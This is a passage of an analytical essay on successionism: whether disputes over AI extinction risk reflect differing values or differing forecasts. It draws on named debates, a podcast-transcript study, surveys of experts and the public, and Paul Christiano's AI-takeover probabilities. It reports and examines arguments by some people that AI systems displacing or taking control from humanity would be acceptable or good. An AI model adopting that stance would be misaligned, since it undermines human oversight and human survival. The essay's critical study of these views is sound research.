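Plan A relies on part of the same idea. One of its co-authors thinks people should eventually hand most things over to AIs if they are good enough at philosophy, which suggests that a superintelligence could answer moral questions better than we can. But the plan first spends a decade making AIs trustworthy, which would be unnecessary if intelligence brought morality with it.

Larry Page's view is the hardest to classify. His confidence in free digital minds could come from a belief that a superintelligence would discover the true morality, but his expectation that people would merge with the machines could explain it just as well.

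## What the cases share and how much of the disagreement is about values

Page is hard to classify because he has never explained himself in public. Others left much better records, but often nobody asked them the question that would have shown what they valued. The table below compares seven of the disputes. The "Signs" column shows which of the three signs of a dispute about values appeared in each: disagreement that would remain even if both sides accepted the same forecast, a reply to a warning that makes a value judgment, or a policy that no forecast would change.

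| Dispute | Announced question | Forecasts | Value judgements | Signs | What hid the values | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 1998 | Should designers give AI a concern for human survival? | Yudkowsky: a superintelligence would be moral, but might still kill us. Bostrom: it might know what is good and not care | Yudkowsky: doing what is right matters more than human survival. Bostrom: human survival matters a great deal | Evaluative reply; fixed policy | Nothing | Very good: messages from the time |
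| Musk and Page, 2015 | None (an argument at a party) | Musk: machines might destroy us. Page: free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well | Musk: pro-human. Page: digital life is desirable | Evaluative reply; agreed forecast only in Musk's version | Page's silence since | Mixed: an eyewitness for the insult, only Musk for the remark about extinction |
| Verdon and Leahy, 2024 | None (technology, AI policy and human values) | Verdon: growth favours intelligence, and people will live alongside AI. Leahy: the future is bad by default | Verdon: the process that made us is good. Leahy: doubts that growth is worth having for its own sake | None clear | The language of physics | Very good: full recording |
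| Hanson and Shapira, 2024 | Is near-term extinction from AGI plausible? | Hanson: below 1%. Shapira: about 50% | Hanson: vastly different descendants are acceptable, killing everyone isn't. Shapira: never stated | None, because nobody asked | The word "descendants" | Good: recording and partial transcript |
| Sutton and Patel, 2025 | None (an interview, mostly about how AI learns) | Both: succession will come. They differ on how far people can shape it | Sutton: we should be proud of it. Patel: it should be good for humans | Agreed forecast, in part; evaluative reply | The word "inevitable" | Very good: full transcript |
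| Faggella and Carson, 2025 | What would make a successor worthy? | Faggella: humans will probably fade out. Carson: AI can remain a tool | Faggella: a worthy successor should take over. Carson: AI should serve people | Evaluative reply; probably agreed forecast | Nothing on stage, but guests spoke anonymously | Good for the speakers, weak for the guests |
| Alexander and critics of handover, 2026 | How should humanity survive superintelligence? | They differ on whether humans can stay in control | Alexander: let a fully aligned AI choose. Critics: people should govern themselves | Agreed forecast, since Alexander stipulates a safe AI | Shared horror of extinction | Good: signed essays and posts |

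In every row, the two sides also disagreed about some matter of fact, so none of these disputes is purely about values. How well a dispute is documented has little to do with how clearly we can see each side's values. Verdon and Leahy talked for about three hours on a public recording, but it is still uncertain whether Verdon would accept replacement. The short remark Musk attributes to Page would make Page's view clear, but we can't be sure that Page made it.

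### Inevitability, the universe and children

Several of these people treat the claim that AI will displace us as a reason to approve of the displacement. Sutton moves from calling it "inevitable" to pride in it, and Verdon moves from what physics favours to what people should help bring about. But someone can expect this outcome without approving of it. The engineer in Teslo's essay spoke of rule by AI "the way one states a banal fact about tides", yet he would have preferred something else.

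Another habit is to judge humanity on a cosmic scale. Sutton asks for the universe's point of view, Verdon writes of its will, Faggella asks "cosmic questions", and the researcher on the hotel balcony was fine with extinction "on the cosmic level". Eight billion deaths look trivial on that scale, but so does anything the AIs might build, so someone who consistently held this view would have no more reason to celebrate our successors than to mourn us. Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" to mean that one individual's good counts as much as another's, and if that is the idea, the people who would die count in full.

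Sutton, Hanson and Shiller also describe AIs as offspring, descendants or progeny. The comparison encourages us to feel about machines what we feel about our children, before anyone has shown that machines are like children in the ways that matter. However, according to Slashdot's excerpt from the Wall Street Journal essay, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and a pioneer of virtual reality, has encountered the idea at AI conferences that having children makes people too loyal to humanity. He calls the idea "crazy." The people who say this may not be the ones who call AIs our children, but anyone who holds both views has to explain why parental love is a good reason to welcome AI but a bias when it makes us loyal to humans.

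The speakers share these habits but want very different things. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking successionism, divides successionists into utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. This division is useful but too simple. The essay counts Sutton as an accelerationist, though he doesn't base his case on energy, and Hanson's appeal to descent fits neither group.

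If AI successors turned out to feel nothing, Shiller and Faggella would be horrified, but Sutton might not be. Supporters of handover, unlike all three, want humans to survive. An alliance of everyone who welcomes some kind of displacement would therefore split as soon as its members had to choose an AI.

### What Koçak and colleagues found

We can't tell from these seven disputes how often arguments about AI risk are really about values, because the disputes became well known partly through the startling things people said in them. To find out, we need evidence that wasn't selected for being startling.

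Koçak and colleagues studied the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, leaving out only two of its 493 episodes. They had two language models independently break each guest's arguments about AI into premises, and a third model combine the results. It sorted the premises into five types:

- facts about the present or past
- forecasts
- causal claims, about what leads to what
- definitions
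- evaluations, about what is desirable

When two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, they accepted 196 without reservation.

The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed the pairs in which both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs as contradictory.

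For each contradictory pair, the models then looked for premises that clashed, and separated "root" clashes from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, had seven clashes, three of which were roots. If they agreed on how gradually AI will improve, four of their other disagreements would also disappear.

Some types of premise are simply more common than others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root clashes with its share of all the premises:

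| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluations | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the rest. Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots. Evaluations account for one in nine, which is less than their share of the premises. So on this podcast, people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do.

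The same method found many disagreements about values when guests discussed another topic, AI companions, where they made up about a third of all clashes. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for instance, didn't dispute evidence that a chatbot can make people less lonely, but thought that human company was better. There were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on companions, too few to establish that values were over-represented, but they show that the models can detect a dispute about values.

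One objection is that a study of transcripts will miss speakers' values because people rarely state them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models reconstruct unstated premises, including evaluations. They also cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months working through their disagreement together. Those experts had time to notice a hidden difference in values, but their disagreement was still mostly about causes and forecasts.

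The second reply is stronger than the first. The models add an unstated premise only when an argument needs one to make sense. Suppose a guest argues that AI won't kill us but privately wouldn't mind if it did. The argument is complete without a premise about whether extinction would be bad, so the models don't add one. When an argument does need such a premise, a model is likely to supply the ordinary view that extinction is terrible, even if the speaker is one of the few who disagree.

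But the 11.1% probably overstates how much people disagree about replacement, because the evaluative category includes opinions about what counts as good evidence. In the comparison of Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the models classified as evaluative Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Someone could reject that premise and still agree with him about what sort of future would be worth having.

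### What surveys of experts found

Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and what they thought of common arguments and objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This is mainly a factual disagreement, since both groups could be equally attached to humanity.

Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who were least concerned also knew the least about such ideas.

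According to Field, many experts are unworried because they haven't encountered the arguments. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already thinks the danger is absurd, or doesn't care about it, has little reason to read about it. We could test this by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of unworried experts and seeing whether they became more worried than the other half. Anyone who understood the arguments, accepted the danger and still didn't mind would be a much better candidate for a hidden difference in values.

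A much larger survey is harder to interpret. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and only 3% put existential risk first. The other 97% may still think extinction is possible and unacceptable. A researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of ruining the job market might well name jobs. That researcher would then be counted in the same 97% as one who would be glad to see machines take over.

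### How common is successionism?

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of AI researchers on whether they would accept being replaced. People who give estimates base them on their own conversations.

Lanier told the Wall Street Journal's essayist that AI researchers regularly discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. He added that the number who believe them is "small", without giving a percentage, but that they hold very influential positions. Both statements can be true, because a few people can talk about an idea a lot, and others may repeat a shocking idea just to see how people react.

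The figure of 5–10% for AI developers goes back to Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2024 he wrote, based on talking to hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seemed okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. AI Frontiers reports his estimate that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter to survive, so we should accept going extinct as most species do. He estimates that about 10% think AI will be morally superior and that the universe would be better if it replaced us.

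These numbers don't fit together well. If nobody holds both views, the total is 15%, more than the highest figure he gave in 2024. The 2024 figure also covers people who would risk extinction for any goal, which might be money or fame rather than a better successor. Critch has worked on extinction risk for many years, so colleagues probably talk to him about it more than to anyone else, and he is likely to remember those who said they didn't mind.

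His estimate could also be too low, because people have reasons to keep quiet. AI Frontiers cites Michael Druggan, who posted such opinions while working at Musk's company xAI. He soon announced that he had lost his job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". After that, a colleague with similar views might not share them even with Critch.

Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover is much higher, but handover is a different view from successionism. She writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", though she has overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and her figure seems to be based on her impression of the people she had met.

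Supporters of handover also want to hand over different things. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Someone who agreed might belong in Teslo's 30–40% and still oppose handing anything over today.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with people at the leading AI laboratories. In June 2026 she told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man at a workshop who thought everyone was worrying about the wrong thing. He asked, "What if the monkeys [humans] are still running the show?" Another influential person told her that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year. She calls such views "successionist-lite" and doesn't think they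 are common in the laboratories.

Lanier, Teslo and Sun all describe a minority, and their agreement is some reason to believe them. But they may partly be describing the same people, since all three rely on conversations in a small social world. "A few per cent of AI researchers" is a reasonable guess, but a survey could easily show that it is several times too high or too low.

### Reasons to doubt that hidden values explain much

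Many people who dismiss the risk of extinction give factual reasons, and we don't need a hidden value to explain their view. In the podcast study, ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Other optimists argued that AI won't want to harm us because people design it, whereas evolution gave animals their drives. Someone who believes either argument can care about humanity and still not worry about extinction. A critic who accuses them of secretly welcoming extinction will probably offend them and won't get to discuss whether they are right about AI.

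Others may never have formed a definite forecast. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that much of the field assumes things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. On this account, unworried researchers differ from worried ones mainly over who has to prove their case. Two people could both put the risk at 10% and dread extinction, yet disagree about whether 10% is enough to justify stopping AI development.

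Critics can also use the charge of successionism to discredit people. An AI Frontiers essay calls the influence of utilitarianism on AI development a "severe insider threat" and suggests that the government may one day need to block it. As evidence of that influence, the essay cites shared houses and marriages among people at Anthropic, though it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction. A shared house is poor evidence of what anyone believes about the future of humanity, and after such an accusation, fewer people will say honestly whether they think replacing humans would be bad.

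The AI Frontiers essay also treats a proposal to share resources as evidence that its supporters would choose AIs over humans. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom once described a division in which AIs capable of enormous well-being get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The essay says that AIs would get the cosmos while "humans get to live in a terrarium", and concludes that utilitarians who could have only one of the two would "almost certainly" choose the AIs. But 0.01% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is ten million stars, far more than "terrarium" suggests. People who propose sharing may care about both humans and AIs, and we would have to ask them what they would do if sharing were impossible.

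Such accusations get worse as people retell them. AI Frontiers writes that Page argued to Musk that AIs should replace humans, but Musk testified only that Page would be fine with it. Jacobin writes that Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction "sentimental nonsense". In Isaacson's account, Page was describing Musk's speech about the flicker of human consciousness. Someone who read only the later versions would be much more confident about Page's values than the evidence allows.

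Finally, a shocking remark may have little influence on what the speaker does. When Sun asked researchers why they were building advanced AI, they told her that it would help humanity, that someone would build it anyway, and that they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they weren't among the builders. Suppose a researcher has all three motives and would also be happy for AI to replace humanity. If we changed their mind about replacement, they would probably keep building AI for the other three reasons.

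Critch has a serious answer to this. He expects companies to automate industries such as mining, construction and manufacturing until machines can maintain an economy without people. Most of humanity would want to stop before then. But if even 1–10% of people didn't mind, they could continue and grow more powerful, because an economy that spends nothing on keeping humans alive may outcompete one that does. This small minority's values would then matter a great deal. But his argument depends on a forecast that the majority will fail to restrain them, and governments have often restrained minorities who were making money, such as slave traders, when enough people cared.

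### Why the view might spread

In his essay, Jan Kulveit suggests a psychological reason why successionism might become more popular. People who build AI and know the arguments that it could kill everyone are uncomfortable, because almost nobody wants to be the villain. They may also be sad that machines will surpass human achievements, and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Kulveit thinks that ideas spread when they relieve this sort of tension. If builders believe that replacing humanity is a noble step in cosmic evolution, they can see themselves as heroes and stop dreading the outcome.

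He expects people to build such ideologies from existing ideas, such as contempt for human failings and faith in progress. He adds that chatbots may help, because those that talk about partnership with humans or claim to be conscious can win sympathy and attention.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit everyone. Some people who welcome AI successors seem never to have feared AI, so they had no fear to relieve. Moravec was looking forward to machine successors in 1988, when he was under much less pressure to justify himself than an engineer at a leading laboratory is today. One can also explain the fear of AI in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of the fear's appeal is the feeling of having a secret and enormously important insight.

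Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he says he is explaining why it might spread, whether or not it is true. If he is right, its popularity will be poor evidence that it is correct, though a belief that people adopt for comfort can still be true. Kulveit also says that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. Derek Shiller does defend replacement, with an argument that has five premises. Refuting it requires showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, and Shiller's state of mind when he wrote it is irrelevant to both.

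## Questions that separate the forecast from the value judgement

Liron Shapira could have found out in a minute whether Robin Hanson would welcome a world without humans by asking him to suppose that there was one. The method is to describe an outcome, ask the other person to assume it happens, and then ask only how good or bad it would be, leaving its likelihood as a separate question.

### Splitting p(doom) into two parts

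Suppose that A, B and C each count it as doom if AI displaces humans and this turns out to be bad, and that they ignore every other harm AI might do. Each person's p(doom) is then:

p(doom) = P(displacement) × P(bad, if displacement happens)

| Person | Chance of displacement | Chance that it would be bad | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |

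A and B disagree about both the forecast and the value judgement. A expects displacement and mostly doesn't mind it, while B dreads it but thinks it unlikely. A and C make the same forecast and disagree about how bad displacement would be. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and call A and B optimists and C a pessimist. If a breakthrough made displacement certain, A's p(doom) would rise to only 10%, while B's would jump to 90%.

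The middle column still mixes facts with values. Suppose A thinks displacement would be bad only if the AIs felt nothing, and puts the chance of that at 10%. C might share A's values but put the chance at 90%. They would then disagree only about whether the AIs would be conscious, which science might one day settle.

We can ask A and C to suppose that the AIs are conscious and that their lives go well. If both figures fall to zero, A and C share a value. If C still thinks displacement would be bad, C objects to something else, such as humans losing control. If A's figure stays at 10%, A's doubt wasn't about consciousness. A may worry that the AIs will use violence, or may be unsure about ethics.

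We should also ask A to suppose that the successors feel nothing. If A still doesn't mind, A's calm didn't depend on the successors being conscious.

### Changing one feature at a time

Because "AI replaces humanity" covers such different futures, it is better to start with one specific, mild case:

*It is the year 2300, and AIs make all the important decisions. Nearly everyone agreed to this, and the change took two centuries. Humans live on in comfort. The AIs are conscious and enjoy their lives, and we would recognise their friendships, jokes and music. How good or bad is this, compared with a future in which humans live equally well and are still in charge?*

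Someone who objects to this case wants humans to be in charge for its own sake, because humans lose nothing else in it. The interviewer can then change one feature at a time, going back to the original case before each change:

1. **Survival:** People had fewer and fewer children, and the last human died peacefully in 2290.
2. **Force:** The AIs killed everyone painlessly.
3. **Consent:** Humans live on, but most of them opposed the change and couldn't stop it.
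4. **Speed:** The change took five years.
5. **Consciousness:** The AIs behave in the same way but feel nothing.
6. **Resemblance:** The AIs are conscious and happy, but have no friendships, jokes or music, and nothing they do would mean anything to us.

People may be surprised by their own answers. Someone who has always said they fear extinction might find the first change sad but tolerable and the fifth unbearable. That person cares most about consciousness, and has more in common with Daniel Faggella than they thought. The question about speed needs a follow-up, since many people dislike fast change only because it leaves no time to correct mistakes. If their objection disappears when the interviewer adds that nobody made any mistakes, it was a forecast that mistakes would happen.

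This method can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, consent may seem unimportant if humans live on in comfort but essential if they die out. If we treat force as one way for humans not to survive, there are five features. With two versions of each, that makes 2⁵ = 32 possible futures, too many to ask one person about. Researchers could instead show each person a few randomly chosen pairs, ask which future in each pair is better, and use thousands of answers to estimate how much each feature matters.

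### Scott Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander lists features that would affect whether he could accept AI successors. The first is consciousness. He thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run at once, and he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

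He also hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make more. Music is less certain to survive, since it may be an accident of how human brains work, and optimising an AI heavily for one goal might remove it.

Each of these conditions involves a forecast about whether AIs will have the feature and a value judgement about how much it matters. An interviewer can separate the two by asking, for example, whether one vast, happy mind would be a worse successor than a billion smaller ones.

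Alexander's remaining topic, whether humans and AIs will merge, is almost entirely a forecast. He is confident that they won't by default. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. To learn the values of people who predict a merger, such as Larry Page or Guillaume Verdon, an interviewer would have to ask them to assume that it won't happen.

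Alexander then imagines successors who meet all his conditions. An alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and the aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He concludes that rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior, and that he would be most willing to be replaced by an AI that didn't use force.

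This is a good test of attitudes to force, but it doesn't test loyalty to our species. If the fleet carried humans from some forgotten colony with the same plan, we would fight them too. To test loyalty, we would have to suppose the aliens were peaceful and ask whether it would matter if they flourished while humanity slowly died out.

### Good compared with what?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, gave "good successor" a more exact meaning in his essay "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018). An AI is a good successor, on his definition, if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth:

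0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

A good successor is therefore one whose future is worth more than 0.9. An interviewer could vary the odds to find out how much someone values a particular successor. A person who would accept at most a 40% chance of extinction to avoid handing the world to a certain AI values a future under that AI at 0.6. The number also depends on attitudes to risk, since a very cautious person might hand the world to a mediocre AI to rule out extinction.

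The word "acceptable" can hide a preference between outcomes. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, a commenter said that machines which fill the universe with paperclips are "not really that bad". Christiano replied that most people think such a universe would be worse than one full of conscious beings having fun. The commenter agreed, but explained that you can be happy with either of two outcomes and still prefer one. Christiano had met few people who were relaxed about a universe of paperclips, and more who thought that an unaligned AI wouldn't make them. The Second view is a forecast about what the AI would do.

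One of Christiano's examples separates what successors are like from where they come from. People simulate the Earth until evolution inside the simulation produces a civilisation almost as advanced as ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. These beings have evolved much as we did, though nobody designed them to share our aims. Christiano asks whether they would matter less if their planets were 10% smaller, or if the programmers had rigged some chance events to help life along, and he tends to think not. He admits that the scheme is wildly impractical, but it can help show what people value. Someone who would accept these successors but reject an AI trained in a data centre probably cares about what kind of mind inherits the world, while someone who rejects both may care about humans in particular.

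Christiano also distinguishes the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare from the claim that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. People often conflate the two, but most people care a great deal about toddlers' welfare without wanting toddlers to govern. He thinks sympathy for AI often comes from comparing it to our children, and that comparing it to a corporation would be just as accurate, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in search of profit. A survey about "our AI descendants" would probably get more sympathetic answers than one about automated companies.

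The opposite picture can also distort the answers. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply to Christiano on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people there see little value in a future run by unaligned AI because they imagine a paperclip maximiser. If so, their view partly reflects a forecast, and they might see more value in the future if a different AI were described to them.

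Judging that a successor would be good doesn't imply that we should build it now. Even if people knew how to make an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would much prefer an aligned one, because people would then have time to think and could still hand over the universe later. An interviewer should therefore ask "Would this successor be good?" and "Should we build it now?" separately.

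### Christiano's separate probabilities

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, partly because people had misunderstood figures he gave on a podcast:

- **22%** for an AI takeover, in which AIs that neither share our values nor care much about helping us govern the world.
- **20%** for most humans dying within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. A takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, account for 9.
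- **46%** for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. This adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

A reader could take any of these figures for Christiano's p(doom). One reader, whose own figure for the last was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50%. The figures also imply that in up to half of takeovers, most people would still be alive ten years after AI made their labour obsolete. Christiano wrote that a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future", though he expects it to be pretty bad.

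The expected loss from an AI takeover depends on both how likely takeover is and how much the AI's future would be worth. In 2018, Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it. If he still thought so in 2023, when he put the chance of takeover at 22%, the expected loss would be 22% × 0.75, or about 16.5% of the value of the future. He was very unsure about the 25%, and said that more thought could take it down to 0% or above 90%. The same takeover forecast would imply an expected loss of 22% if the AI recovered none of the lost value, and about 2% if it recovered 90%.

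Interviewers also need to ask what a probability is conditional on. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano gave a figure of 10–20% for the loss of humanity's potential, and Filan asked whether this assumed that people had failed to align AI. Christiano said it didn't. If it had, and the chance of failure were one in three, the overall figure would have been only about 3–7%.

### Peter Thiel's hesitation

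In June 2025 Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed the investor Peter Thiel for the podcast episode *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*. Douthat asked whether talk of building a "machine god" was hype, delusion or something to worry about. The Nation (2025) quotes him as then saying, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel hesitated and said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on how long he was taking, Thiel answered, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said yes, but added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems", and then talked about overcoming death.

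Thiel's pause could suggest indifference to human survival. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, an essay on the interview, appeared under the label "elegant-nihilism", though its author conceded that Thiel had said nothing "overtly monstrous". Or Thiel may hope that people will change so much that he wasn't sure "the human race" would still describe them, which fits what he said next. The episode's chapter list calls this part "How will the human race evolve? Should it?" He may also have paused to consider how his answer would look in print.

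His "Yes" doesn't settle the matter either, because anyone has a strong reason to say yes when an interviewer has just pointed out that they are hesitating over human survival.

Thiel was right that the question contained several others. Douthat didn't say who counts as the human race, how long it should endure, or what would take its place. He could have asked Thiel whether the human race would have endured if everyone who wanted to had become immortal and far cleverer, until nobody had an unmodified human body. Then he could have asked whether it would be just as good if AIs with no human past lived in place of these people. A transhumanist would probably say yes to the first question but might well say no to the second, while a successionist could say yes to the second.

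### What surveys of AI researchers ask

In the largest survey of its kind, researchers were told what technology to assume, but the possible answers included a value judgement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median researcher gave the worst category 5%, and the mean was 9%.

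The question gives a researcher who would welcome conscious successors no clear way to say so. Because it is about effects on humanity and describes extinction as an extremely bad effect, this researcher would probably put even a peaceful replacement in the worst category. Their 5% would then look the same as the 5% of a colleague who dreads that outcome.

Other questions in the survey asked for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 30% chance that people permanently hand control to a kind AI. The researcher could answer 2% or 32%, depending on whether they think life under a kind AI counts as severe disempowerment. Researchers still use this wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for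 the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap.

Wording can affect even pure forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others only about cases caused by human inability to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second.

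Survey respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve, such as AI spreading false information. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a respondent considered a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Experiments on human extinction

Psychologists have got closer to people's values by stipulating the outcome. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes:

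- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and human extinction as worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked them whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The first difference is greater if the number of deaths is what matters, but the second is greater if what matters is losing humanity's whole future, because people could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80%. Parfit thought the second was greater, but expected most people to disagree.

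Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that if humanity survived, it would go on to a very long and happy future. The table shows how many thought the second difference was greater:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
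|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students. The effect of the sterilisation version was clear in Britain but just missed statistical significance in the United States. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those in this group who gave the usual ranking, 86% thought the second difference was greater even in the basic version.

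A campaigner and a member of the public may both say that extinction would be terrible, while one is thinking mainly of the lost future and the other mainly of the deaths. Someone who minds only the deaths would not object to a peaceful replacement. Someone who minds the lost future might not object either, if they thought the AIs' future would be just as good.

The experiments don't test this, because none of the versions includes AI successors. In the very good future version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, but AIs might preserve these. Researchers could add a version in which everyone dies but conscious AIs carry on human culture and flourish. If the 77% in Britain fell back towards 23%, many people would apparently be treating the AIs' future as a substitute for ours. If the figure stayed near 77%, they would want the future to include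 humans.

A forecast can also affect the answer to a conditional question. In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and the better participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51). They were comparing extinction with whatever they thought would happen otherwise. A well-designed question therefore has to describe both outcomes, as the very good future version does.

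In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years and, separately, how likely that was. In each of three samples, 66–70% said it would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median estimate of the likelihood was 5% in the United States and 15% in China.

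The 7–9% is close to some of Andrew Critch's estimates of how many AI developers would accept human extinction. It represents only 12 to 17 people in each sample, but it suggests that this view may not be much more common among AI developers than among other people. The people in the samples who hold it aren't necessarily successionists, since some may think that other animals would be better off without us.

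Most people Coleman and colleagues asked had pictured extinction as a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. On average, participants still thought a painless extinction would be bad, though less so. One of their main reasons was the loss of all human progress. AI successors might continue that progress, so we can't assume the same people would oppose replacement as strongly.

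### What polls in 2026 asked

No poll published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public whether replacement or handover would itself be bad. The closest is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% of whom wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Some may want one because AI could be dangerous, and others because they think humans should always have the final say. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking whether they would still want an off switch for an AI that was certain never to do harm.

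A headline can also present an answer about priorities as a value judgement. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the headline are voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top-two issue.

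These voters may still care about extinction. They may think politicians can't do anything about it, or they may be more worried about next month's rent. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group of Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet 66% of the same group said extinction would be bad.

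### What can go wrong

People may give the answer that sounds respectable. Anonymous surveys help, and researchers can give even stronger protection with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell what any single "yes" means, but if p is the share of people whose true answer is yes, then:

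share who say yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × p

If 53% of AI researchers said they would accept being replaced, the true share would be about 6%. The coin tosses also add noise. With 1,000 researchers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so 6% would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 4,000, it would be about 3 points.

Social pressure can also push people to say that human extinction would be fine. A guest at a party full of successionists might say it to sound bold, and the researcher on the hotel balcony might have answered differently if he had been talking to his parents.

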